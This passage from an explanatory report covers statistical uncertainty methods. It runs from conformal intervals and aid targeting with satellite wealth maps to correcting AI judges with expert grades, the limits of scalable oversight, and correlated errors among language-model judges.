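2. Take n surveyed villages that the model did not train on, called the calibration set, and list the sizes of its errors there from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the coverage and round up to a whole number, k. The margin is the kth smallest error.
4. Give each new village an interval that extends by this margin on either side of its estimate.

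Suppose the errors in nine villages are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 19 points. For 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the margin is the ninth-smallest error, 19, and an estimate of 40 becomes an interval from 21 to 59. For 80% coverage, k is 8 and the margin is 13. For 95% coverage, k is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth error, so nine villages are too few to guarantee that coverage with any finite margin.

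The method works because a new village's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, so it has only a one-in-ten chance of being the largest. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

The guarantee requires the calibration villages and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one population. The chance that the interval contains the truth is then at least the chosen coverage. If no errors are tied, it exceeds that coverage by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration villages.

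That chance is an average over all the calibration sets and new villages that could have been drawn, so coverage with a particular calibration set may be lower. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine calibration errors are among the smallest 80% of the model's errors, in which case the "90%" intervals cover less than 80% of villages. With 1,000 calibration villages, coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

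### Wide intervals from an accurate model

*Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to satellite estimates of wealth in Africa. Some of these researchers also proposed the corrections for shrinkage. The data covered about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 countries, surveyed between about 1990 and 2020. The wealth index runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them.

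A fixed margin is equally wide for places that are easy or hard to estimate, so they trained the model to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of each neighbourhood's possible wealth as well as the middle value. These two percentiles form an initial interval whose width varies by neighbourhood. The calibration step then measures how far the surveyed values fall outside such intervals and moves both ends of every interval outward by the same amount. If the model gives 30 to 50 and the correction is 4, the final interval is 26 to 54. Calibration raised the share of held-out neighbourhoods whose surveyed value fell within the 90% interval from 79.5% to 90.0%.

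The model's R² was 0.75, near the top of the range in recent studies, but the median 90% interval was 28.7 points wide. An interval of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and contains about 40% of the neighbourhoods in the data. Households at the bottom of the interval have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the top have televisions and refrigerators.

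The intervals can be wide even though the R² is high. With an R² of 0.75, the typical error is still half the standard deviation of the true values, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval has to be about 3.3 typical errors wide. Other models with a similar R² on the same data would therefore need intervals of similar width. Some of the width comes from survey noise, which a better model could not remove.

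### Below, above or indeterminate

An agency deciding who is eligible for aid needs to know only which side of the poverty line a neighbourhood is on. Pettersson and colleagues set the line at 20 points and label a neighbourhood "above" if its whole calibrated interval is above the line, "below" if the whole interval is below it, and "indeterminate" if the interval crosses it. Leaving unclear cases undecided is called abstention.

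Ordinary intervals are more cautious than this decision requires. A poor neighbourhood can get the wrong label only if its lower bound is too high, and a better-off one only if its upper bound is too low. The researchers therefore calibrate each bound separately:

1. Take the calibration neighbourhoods that are truly poor. Find a cut-off that the lower bounds of at most 5% of such places should exceed, and label a new neighbourhood "above" only if its lower bound is higher than that.
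2. Take the better-off calibration neighbourhoods that the first step did not label "above". Find a cut-off for their upper bounds in the same way, and label a new neighbourhood "below" only if its upper bound is lower than that.

With 19 poor calibration neighbourhoods, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the first cut-off is the highest of their 19 lower bounds. If that cut-off is 24, a neighbourhood with a lower bound of 22 stays undecided, even though the model's original interval is entirely above the line. If the cut-off is 17, a neighbourhood with a lower bound of 18 is classified as "above". Calibration can therefore make the rule stricter or looser, and in the African data it made the rule looser.

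| Method | Poor places labelled "above" | Better-off places labelled "below" | Places decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Separate calibration of each bound | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Point estimates classify every neighbourhood but mislabel a fifth of the poor ones. Both kinds of ordinary interval make few errors but leave most neighbourhoods unclassified. Calibrating each bound separately classifies more than two thirds of neighbourhoods, with an error rate at the allowed limit.

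The 5% is a share of all poor or all better-off neighbourhoods, including those the rule leaves undecided. About 7% of the labels it assigned were wrong (5.0 ÷ 69.3). Where poverty is common, a much larger share of the "above" labels can be wrong. Suppose 800 of a region's 1,000 neighbourhoods are poor. The rule stays within its 5% limit if it wrongly labels 40 of them "above". If it also correctly gives that label to 120 of the other 200, a quarter of the neighbourhoods labelled "above" are poor.

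### Giving, withholding or surveying

The same paper extends the rule into a procedure for distributing aid. An agency first chooses the largest exclusion error it will accept, then withholds aid from places labelled "above", pays places labelled "below" and surveys the indeterminate ones, paying those that turn out to be eligible. The cap on exclusion determines the first cut-off. For the second, the procedure tries many values and uses the calibration data to pick the one that should give the largest payment:

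payment per neighbourhood = (budget − cost of surveys) ÷ number of neighbourhoods paid

A looser cut-off saves on surveys but sends money to more ineligible places. A stricter one does the opposite.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 neighbourhoods are eligible, each survey costs $100, and the agency accepts leaving out 4% of the eligible ones. The procedure withholds aid from 510 neighbourhoods, 10 of them eligible. It pays 190 without a survey, 140 of them eligible, and surveys the other 300, which identifies the remaining 100 eligible ones. Paying everyone and surveying everyone each skip 4% of neighbourhoods at random, so that all the strategies leave out the same share of eligible ones. With a budget of $100,000, the procedure compares with the alternatives as follows.

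| Strategy | Surveys | Neighbourhoods paid | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 0 | 960 | $104 |
| Survey everyone | 960 | 240 | $17 |
| Give, withhold or survey | 300 | 290 | $241 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 240 | $417 |

Pettersson and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for 17 African countries. For each country, they used a model that had not been trained on that country, and they treated the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods as eligible. They varied the accepted exclusion error from 0 to 30%. On average, the procedure gave more aid per eligible recipient than any other feasible strategy at every level, and its results came closer to those possible with perfect knowledge as the accepted error rose.

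However, the simulated budget was exactly the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so doing that would leave no money for aid. This makes surveying everywhere a very easy baseline to beat. If the budget in the example were $1 million, surveying every neighbourhood would leave $3,767 for each eligible one. The best option under the new procedure would be to survey all 490 places it had not screened out, which would allow payments of $3,963, only 5% more. The procedure's advantage is largest when surveys are expensive compared with the aid.

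Eligibility is also all or nothing. Leaving out a neighbourhood with a wealth score of 19 counts as much as leaving out one with a score of 2, and paying one with a score of 21 counts as pure waste. Paying that neighbourhood might do more good than spending the money to find out that it is just over the eligibility line. The researchers suggest replacing the line with a measure of benefit that depends on how poor people are.

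### Using the margins in a new country

The guarantee does not carry over from calibration villages in Kenya to villages in Ethiopia, because the two groups are not exchangeable. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested five ways of making 90% intervals, including conformal prediction, on six real-world image datasets where the test data differed from the training data. For satellite wealth estimates in African countries absent from the training data, the intervals contained the true value 82–89% of the time, which was one of the better results. For heart volumes in ultrasound images, the figure was 60–80%. No method reached 90% on any of the six datasets.

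One repair is to give more weight to calibration villages that resemble those in the new country. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that this restores the guarantee if the right weights are known. For example, if herding villages make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the new country, each herding village's error should get a weight of 5 and every other error a weight of 0.56. Weighting also makes the margin less stable, because 100 villages weighted this way provide only about as much information as 36 unweighted ones.

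In practice, researchers have to estimate the weights. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) tested this on satellite wealth data from nine held-out countries. The goal was for intervals to miss at most 10% of true values in at least 95% of trials. Two methods that ignored the difference between countries exceeded the 10% limit in 26% and 29% of trials, even though their average miss rate was below 9%. The paper's weighted method exceeded it in 1.6% of trials, with intervals about 12% wider. The test left out cases where the old and new images had too little in common, so it provides little evidence about very unfamiliar countries.

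Weighting corrects for a different mix of villages, but it still relies on outcome stability. If villages that look alike are poorer in the new country, the intervals can fail while every check based on images alone looks normal, and only new surveys would reveal the problem.

The same caution applies to the map of Africa for 2021 that Pettersson and colleagues published. They calibrated it on older survey locations and call its intervals descriptive, because nobody has established the intervals' coverage across the map. For real programmes, they recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region.

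### Groups that the average does not protect

Even within one country, intervals that cover 90% of true values on average may cover far fewer for some groups. If 80% of places are rural and their intervals cover 95% of true values, the average will be 90% even if the urban intervals cover only 70%. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, found that intervals for satellite wealth estimates covered too few rural places when calibrated only on urban ones, and vice versa.

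This also matters for the cap on exclusion error. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 poor neighbourhoods are in cities. A programme that withholds aid from 50 poor neighbourhoods has an exclusion error of 5%, but if all 50 are urban, it has missed half of the urban poor neighbourhoods. This could happen because satellite models tend to associate built-up areas with wealth, and in the African simulations the procedure mostly withheld aid from dense city centres.

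An agency that knows which places are urban can calibrate urban and rural places separately and cap the exclusion error in each group. Each group needs enough surveyed places, and the agency can't extend this approach to single villages. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can generally guarantee coverage for each exact set of characteristics. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) finds that useful guarantees for subgroups are possible if researchers limit which subgroups the guarantees cover and set a minimum subgroup size.

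### Checking the confident estimates

The aid procedure never surveys places where the model is confident, so the follow-up surveys will not find the error if the model confidently classifies a slum as a wealthy district. A recent random calibration survey of the same country gives some protection because it includes places where the model is confident. Random checks are most necessary when the calibration data are old or come from elsewhere, or when the programme runs for years while living conditions change.

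Random checks also matter if the agency wants to estimate an overall poverty rate from its surveys. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to do this when uncertain places have a higher chance of selection. For each surveyed place, they divide the model's error by the chance that the place had of being surveyed, so that it also represents similar places that nobody visited:

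corrected average = average estimate for all places + (sum of (truth − estimate) ÷ chance of being surveyed) ÷ number of places

In their experiments, this could save more than 80% of the labels that random sampling without a model would need. But every place still needs some chance of selection, and one large error in a place with a tiny chance can swamp the result. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can therefore lead to very noisy estimates. Zrnic and Candès's remedy is to mix the two kinds of sampling:

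chance of being surveyed = (1 − τ) × targeted chance + τ × equal chance for everyone

Suppose a model is confident about 800 villages and uncertain about 200, and the agency can survey 100. Purely targeted sampling would give each uncertain village a 50% chance of being surveyed and the others none, while equal sampling would give every village a 10% chance. Setting τ to 0.5 averages the two, so the chances are 30% and 5%, and interviewers visit about 60 of the uncertain villages and 40 of the others. If the model is wrong about 2 of those 40, this suggests about 40 errors among the 800 villages, because each surveyed village represents 20. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 5 to 135 errors, but purely targeted sampling would have found none of them.

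In the earlier example with 1,000 neighbourhoods, the agency could survey 60 of the 510 it had denied aid. It should find about one eligible neighbourhood if 10 of the 510 are eligible, as planned, and about six if 50 are. The surveys would cost $6,000 and reduce each payment from $241 to about $221.

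## Grading AI outputs with a limited number of expert checks

A company that wants to know how often its AI system gives correct tax advice has much the same problem as a government with a poverty map. It has thousands of answers but can afford to have experts check only a few hundred. A random sample of expert grades can correct the company's estimate, just as a random sample of surveys corrects a poverty map's estimates, as long as experts can tell which answers are right.

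### When the truth becomes available

People can check some AI outputs immediately. For example, AI systems in 2026 can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but doesn't need to follow the proof.

For other outputs, the correct answer becomes known only later. If someone asks a model in late 2026 how many people Congo's next census will count, nobody can grade the answer until after the headcount planned for July 2027. Grading it will then take almost no work, but it will come too late for anyone who had to act on the forecast.

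Many AI outputs need an expert to grade them. *EuroExec* (2026) compares language models with expert judgment on decisions that European executives face, and relies on people to grade the open-ended answers. Such a study is hard to repeat for each new model because the original experts may no longer be available, and a second group of graders would produce somewhat different scores.

For some outputs, the truth may never be available. In their 2026 lecture, Dell and Rambachan had language models label speeches in the US Congress as favourable, neutral or hostile to immigration. On one view they describe, no feasible procedure could reveal a speech's true tone, and every label, expert or model, is an imperfect proxy for it. Hiring more experts would make the labels more consistent but could not show whether they were correct.

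### Correcting an AI judge

Because experts are expensive, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that people commonly report the judge's raw score with no correction or margin of error. That score is the share of answers the judge approves:

judge's score = accuracy × share of correct answers approved + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers approved

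Suppose 60% of the tax answers are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of all the answers. Having the same judge grade more answers won't bring that figure closer to 60%.

Prediction-powered inference can correct for the judge's errors, as it does for maps. Suppose the judge approves 65% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade a random 400 of them and find 240 correct. The judge wrongly approved 48 of the 400 and wrongly rejected 24, so it approved 24 too many overall, or 6% of the sample. Subtracting 6 points from 65% gives a corrected accuracy of 59%. With the weighted version of the method, this estimate is as precise as one from about 635 expert grades alone.

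Researchers have adapted the method to AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how precise the basic correction is when the judge either approves or rejects each answer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search engines, where people grade single documents but the score is for a whole page of results. The researchers tried it on a public benchmark and in a live product test.

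### Changing the judge, the prompt or the system

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. Dell and Rambachan describe research in which GPT models sorted 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy area, using various prompts. The researchers then estimated how a bill's topic was related to its sponsor's party and other traits. The estimated relationships differed in size and statistical significance across models and prompts, and some changed sign.

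A small difference in labelling can reverse a comparison. Suppose 20% of one party's bills and 18% of the other's concern health. Changing the prompt to include veterans' hospitals under health might add 1 percentage point to the first party's share and 5 to the second's, which would put the second party ahead. Dell and Rambachan's advice to pay for a small, high-quality validation sample applies here. If experts label the sample by a careful set of written rules, researchers can correct any model's labels towards the same standard, whatever the prompt.

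Experts' time is also a reason to reuse their grades. If the judge approves the same shares of correct and wrong answers whatever system it grades, a company can measure those shares once and apply them to later systems:

accuracy = (judge's score − share of wrong answers approved) ÷ J

Here J is the share of correct answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction that stays valid on new data if an assumption about the judge holds, and describes that assumption as mild and realistic. The equivalent assumption for maps is measurement stability, which means that places with the same true value get the same score, and it can fail in the same way.

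Suppose the judge approves 80% of an old system's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so J is 0.5. The old system is 60% accurate, and its score is also 60%. A new system is 65% accurate, but it writes in an unfamiliar style, and the judge approves only 70% of its correct answers and still 30% of its wrong ones. Its score is 56%, which the formula turns into (56 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 52%. The new system is 5 points better but appears 8 points worse, because dividing by J doubles the 4-point gap between the raw scores.

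Fiedler found an error of this kind in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that reused one model's grades for the other ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing expert grades between them, although this uses some of the grades that sharing was supposed to save.

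### How many expert grades a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction can save more than half of the expert grades. To match the precision of 400 expert grades, the company would still need at least 200, even if the judge graded a million answers for free. The proof relies on these conditions:

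- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge either approves or rejects it.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.
- The experts grade a random sample in which every answer has the same chance of selection.
- The correction is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, and it uses only the grades, not the content of the questions.

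The limit arises because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it grades. Suppose a system gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and the judge also misgrades 10 of every 100. The number of expert checks saved depends on r², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' grades, and r² depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

| The judge's 10 mistakes | r² | 400 expert grades are worth about |
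|---|---|---|
| It rejects 10 correct answers | 0.44 | 720 |
| It rejects 5 correct answers and approves 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 500 |
| It approves all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 400 |

The first judge is the most useful because it catches every wrong answer. But half of the 20 answers it rejects are right, so experts still have to find out which. As the system's accuracy approaches 100%, r² for such a judge rises towards 0.5 and the saving towards half. All three judges agree with the experts on 90% of answers, even though the last one approves everything, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a judge is useful.

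Without correction, a weak judge can even rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. System A gets the same 80 questions right and 5 more, while system B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks A wrong on the 5 questions where they disagree, and B wrong on 10. It therefore scores A at 95% and B at 90%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 90%.

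In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible reduction in expert checks was usually less than half and often much less. With approve-or-reject verdicts, it exceeded half only when the leading models of the time judged a far weaker one.

The best way around the limit is to find tasks that are easier to check than to do. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the system, the theoretical limit rises from 2 times the number of expert grades to 10 times. The proof doesn't cover sampling that targets uncertain answers, though dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each rarely beat the limit for strong models.

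Asking a narrower question can also reduce the number of expert grades needed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers a company that wants to know only whether a new version of a system is worse than the old one. Neither version has an advantage where both give the same answer, so experts need to grade only the cases where the answers differ. If that is 10% of cases, the company needs roughly a tenth as many grades. An AI judge can choose which of these cases the experts see first. A bad judge wastes experts' time but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being selected and the judge chooses before anyone sees the expert's grade.

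### Ruling out rare errors

Some errors are so harmful that the company needs to know they almost never happen. Suppose it wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of answers would lead a customer to break the law. Experts check 3,000 random answers and find no such error. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.1%.

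When experts find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, or about 0.1% for 3,000 checks. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 checks take 1,000 hours, and lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 10,000 hours. A single error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. If experts miss half of the errors in the outputs they check, finding none in 3,000 checks rules out only error rates above 0.2%.

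An AI judge is of limited help here. If it flags 1% of answers as suspicious, experts can check all of those, but they would still need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers from the other 99% to show that fewer than 0.1% of them contain the error.

Checking a system's confidence is harder still. A system is well calibrated if it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and so on at every level. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studied the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and proved that the error in estimating it from random checks shrinks only with the cube root of their number:

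estimation error ≈ (L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)

Here ε is the share of answers the system gets wrong, m is the number of checked answers, and L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence rises. With an error rate of 15%, 14,042 questions and L = 1, the formula gives 2.2 percentage points. The margin of error for accuracy on the same questions is about 0.6 points. Halving the margin for accuracy takes four times as many checks, while halving the estimation error for calibration takes eight times as many.

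More accurate systems also need more checks if the estimate must be precise relative to their error rate. To estimate the gap to within half the error rate, the formula gives about 800 checks for a system that is wrong 10% of the time and 80,000 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. These figures are rough because the proof establishes how the number of checks grows but not its exact size.

The bound describes the worst case, so a real system may be easier to check. It assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence and that the system's confidence scores cluster near its actual accuracy. The proof leaves a small logarithmic factor unresolved. If auditors can choose which confidence levels to sample, the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of checks and no longer depends on L.

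Wang also applies the bound too broadly. On 390 questions about macroeconomics, one model scored 89% and another 78%, but Wang treats the difference as noise because it is smaller than the 13.7-point limit for calibration. An ordinary comparison of accuracy has a standard error of less than 3 points here, so the difference is clear. Wang also claims that a judge without expert labels, however capable, provides no information about calibration. This holds only if nothing is known about how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth.

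### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a system's accuracy from such answers. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully check themselves. The method works for multiple-choice questions:

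1. Assign each possible answer to an expert in that field.
2. For each question, pick one of the possible answers at random and ask its expert whether it is correct.
3. If the expert says yes, the question has an ordinary label. If the expert says no, record that answer as ruled out.
4. Among the questions with a ruled-out answer, count how often the system chose it.

With K options, the formula is:

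accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions where the system chose the ruled-out answer

Suppose each question has four options, and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the system answers wrongly, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing the ruled-out option. If it chooses that option on 5% of questions, then 15% of its answers are wrong and its accuracy is 85%.

Ruling out one option provides less information than identifying the right one. With four options and 85% accuracy, the method needs about 3.4 times as many labels for the same precision. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it needs 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining ruled-out answers with any available ordinary labels.

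Their tests used questions with known answers and generated the experts' replies from those answers, so they don't show how real specialists would perform. The formula also multiplies experts' mistakes. If 2% of the ruled-out answers are actually correct, the estimate in the example falls from 85% to about 80%. The random choice in step 2 matters because experts who could pick which option to rule out might choose the most obviously wrong one. The system rarely chooses that option, so its accuracy would look too high.

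### How AI assistance affects the expert's grade

Every correction treats the expert's grade as the ground truth, but experts increasingly use AI to produce that grade. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Paid raters without special training in fact-checking judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged the same sentences, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with labels from high-quality human raters.

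| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single human raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with human majority on the 280 sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with humans shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Search results and quotations alone helped raters where the AI was right and did no clear harm where it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided raters where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong.

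The gains in the table may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they report results on. Some of the raters in the last row had also taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of their advantage. In a later round with more practised raters, unaided humans and the AI together reached 90.3%. Search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

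*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on more varied tasks, found almost no benefit from combining people and AI. On questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other things, accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3% for the combination. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to help identify those questions.

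Assistance is particularly risky when the grades will be used to correct an AI judge. In the tax example, the judge was wrong on 72 of the 400 sampled answers. Suppose the experts see its verdicts first and accept half of its errors of each kind. The judge's score would then seem 3 points too high instead of 6, so the corrected accuracy would be 62% instead of 59%. The margin of error would also shrink, because the judge would appear to make fewer mistakes.

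*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar effect. Twelve experts graded teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and explanations. Their average error fell by 0.14 points when measured against the study's main ground truth, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 points against references made without AI. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) warns that errors in the reference labels can make AI assistance look more useful than it is and hide cases where people rely on it too much. Experts whose grades will serve as ground truth should therefore record them before they see any AI verdict.

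### Checking whether people understand what they approve

Experts can also approve work that they haven't really understood. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, more than people can carefully review. The paper proposes that independent auditors regularly test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it:

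1. The auditors choose an experiment, dataset or other piece of work, partly at random, and study it.
2. They meet the people responsible, who explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. These people may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.
3. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer.
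4. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can lead to the withdrawal of earlier releases.

Nobody has yet shown that such audits make AI research safer. They would not replace checks of the work itself, because a team can understand its work and still be wrong about it. But they could show how reliable approvals are. If reviewers cannot explain a quarter of the work they approved, their approvals are poor ground truth for grading an AI system.

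The calculation used for finding rare errors also gives the number of audits needed. If teams would fail on 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, that chance is only 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as large amounts of code with few comments from human reviewers.

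## Judging AI outputs when no one can label the hard cases

Some AI outputs are too hard for any available expert to grade. An AI system might write a million lines of code that nobody can follow, or predict which of two research plans will turn out better. A company that relies on such outputs has no validation sample, like someone mapping poverty in a country that has never had a household survey. Researchers have tried to work without one by checking whether several models agree, by training models on easier cases that people can check, and by testing whether a model's judgments are consistent with one another.

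### Inferring accuracy from agreement

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the truth. Dell and Rambachan explain the idea for yes-or-no questions. Three judges who each approve or reject an answer can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so they provide seven separate figures. There are also seven unknowns: the share of answers that are correct and, for each judge, the shares of correct and wrong answers that it approves. The seven figures reveal all seven unknowns if two conditions hold:

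- Each judge approves correct answers more often than wrong ones.
- The judges' errors are independent given the truth. Among wrong answers, for example, the ones that fool one judge are no more likely than the rest to fool another.

Suppose, as a simple case, that all the judges have the same accuracy, and that it is the same for correct and wrong answers. If that accuracy is 80%, two judges will both be right on 64% of answers and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Someone who sees 68% agreement can work backwards to 80% accuracy. If the judges approve 56% of the answers, the share that is correct is (56 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 60%. The full method needs a third judge because real judges differ in accuracy.

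The calculation goes wrong if the judges share errors. Two judges who are 80% accurate but make exactly the same mistakes will always agree, so the formula will put their accuracy at 100%. Similarly, the close agreement between the two top-down population maps of Zamfara state was weak evidence because both maps relied on census figures.

### Why several models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

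Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Part of the excess may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but shared errors violate the independence condition whatever their cause.

Dell and Rambachan found the same problem in labels for congressional bills and speeches. They measured how far pairs of prompts given to one model departed from independence, using expert labels as the truth. For bills, the departures were 3 to 6 times the threshold for rejecting independence, and for speeches about immigration they were 8 to 20 times the threshold.

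Newer models have not solved this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

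effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three, it gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judgments. Ten judgments from weaker open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding five of those weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Although this larger panel was the most independent, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges above.

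Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing model families may help less than people expect. If two judges each accept a share p of false claims, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, as does lowering each judge's error rate to 8%. In one set of experiments on 15 open-weight models, pairing judges from different model families lowered the correlation by about 0.1, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, that share rose slightly.

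A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

Agreement among models can still be a useful check when the models are strong and the questions have definite answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that it can work better than a model trained to grade each step of a solution. On six of 198 science problems, the paper's panel of models agreed on a wrong answer. The paper counts four of these, or 2% of the 198, as genuine shared errors. In one chemistry problem, for example, the models all followed the same convention for reporting a quantity of heat. The researchers could find these cases only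 because they had the answers, and the rate of shared errors may be higher on problems that nobody can solve.

### Ranges instead of a single figure

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) drop the independence condition in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They prove that the judges' verdicts then can't narrow down the true rate of correct answers, however many judges there are, because the verdicts could be unrelated to the truth and so compatible with any rate from 0 to 100%. Assuming that judges approve correct answers at least as often as wrong ones isn't enough, because they could still approve both equally often.

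Outside evidence about the judges narrows the range. Suppose a judge flags a share w of chatbot responses as toxic. If it flags at least a share a of the toxic responses and correctly passes at least a share b of the others, then:

(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ true share of toxic responses ≤ w ÷ a

The upper limit applies if every flag is right and the judge misses as many toxic responses as *a* allows. The lower limit applies if the judge misses none and wrongly flags as many harmless responses as *b* allows.

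Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had found toxic. The judges were three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, including 79.5% of the toxic ones, and correctly passed 87.1% of the others. The formula gives a range for the toxic share from 0.433 ÷ 0.871 = 50% to 0.562 ÷ 0.795 = 71%.

| What the researchers use | Range for the toxic share |
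|---|---|
| The verdicts alone | 0–100% |
| The number of flags per response and the judges' average accuracy | 35–73% |
| Each judge's verdicts and its own accuracy | 50–71% |
| The same, allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures | 47–74% |

The Dawid–Skene method, applied to the same verdicts, gives a single figure of about 51%, which is 14 points too low. It also implies that GPT-4 catches 97% of toxic responses, because it counts the judges' shared errors as correct verdicts.

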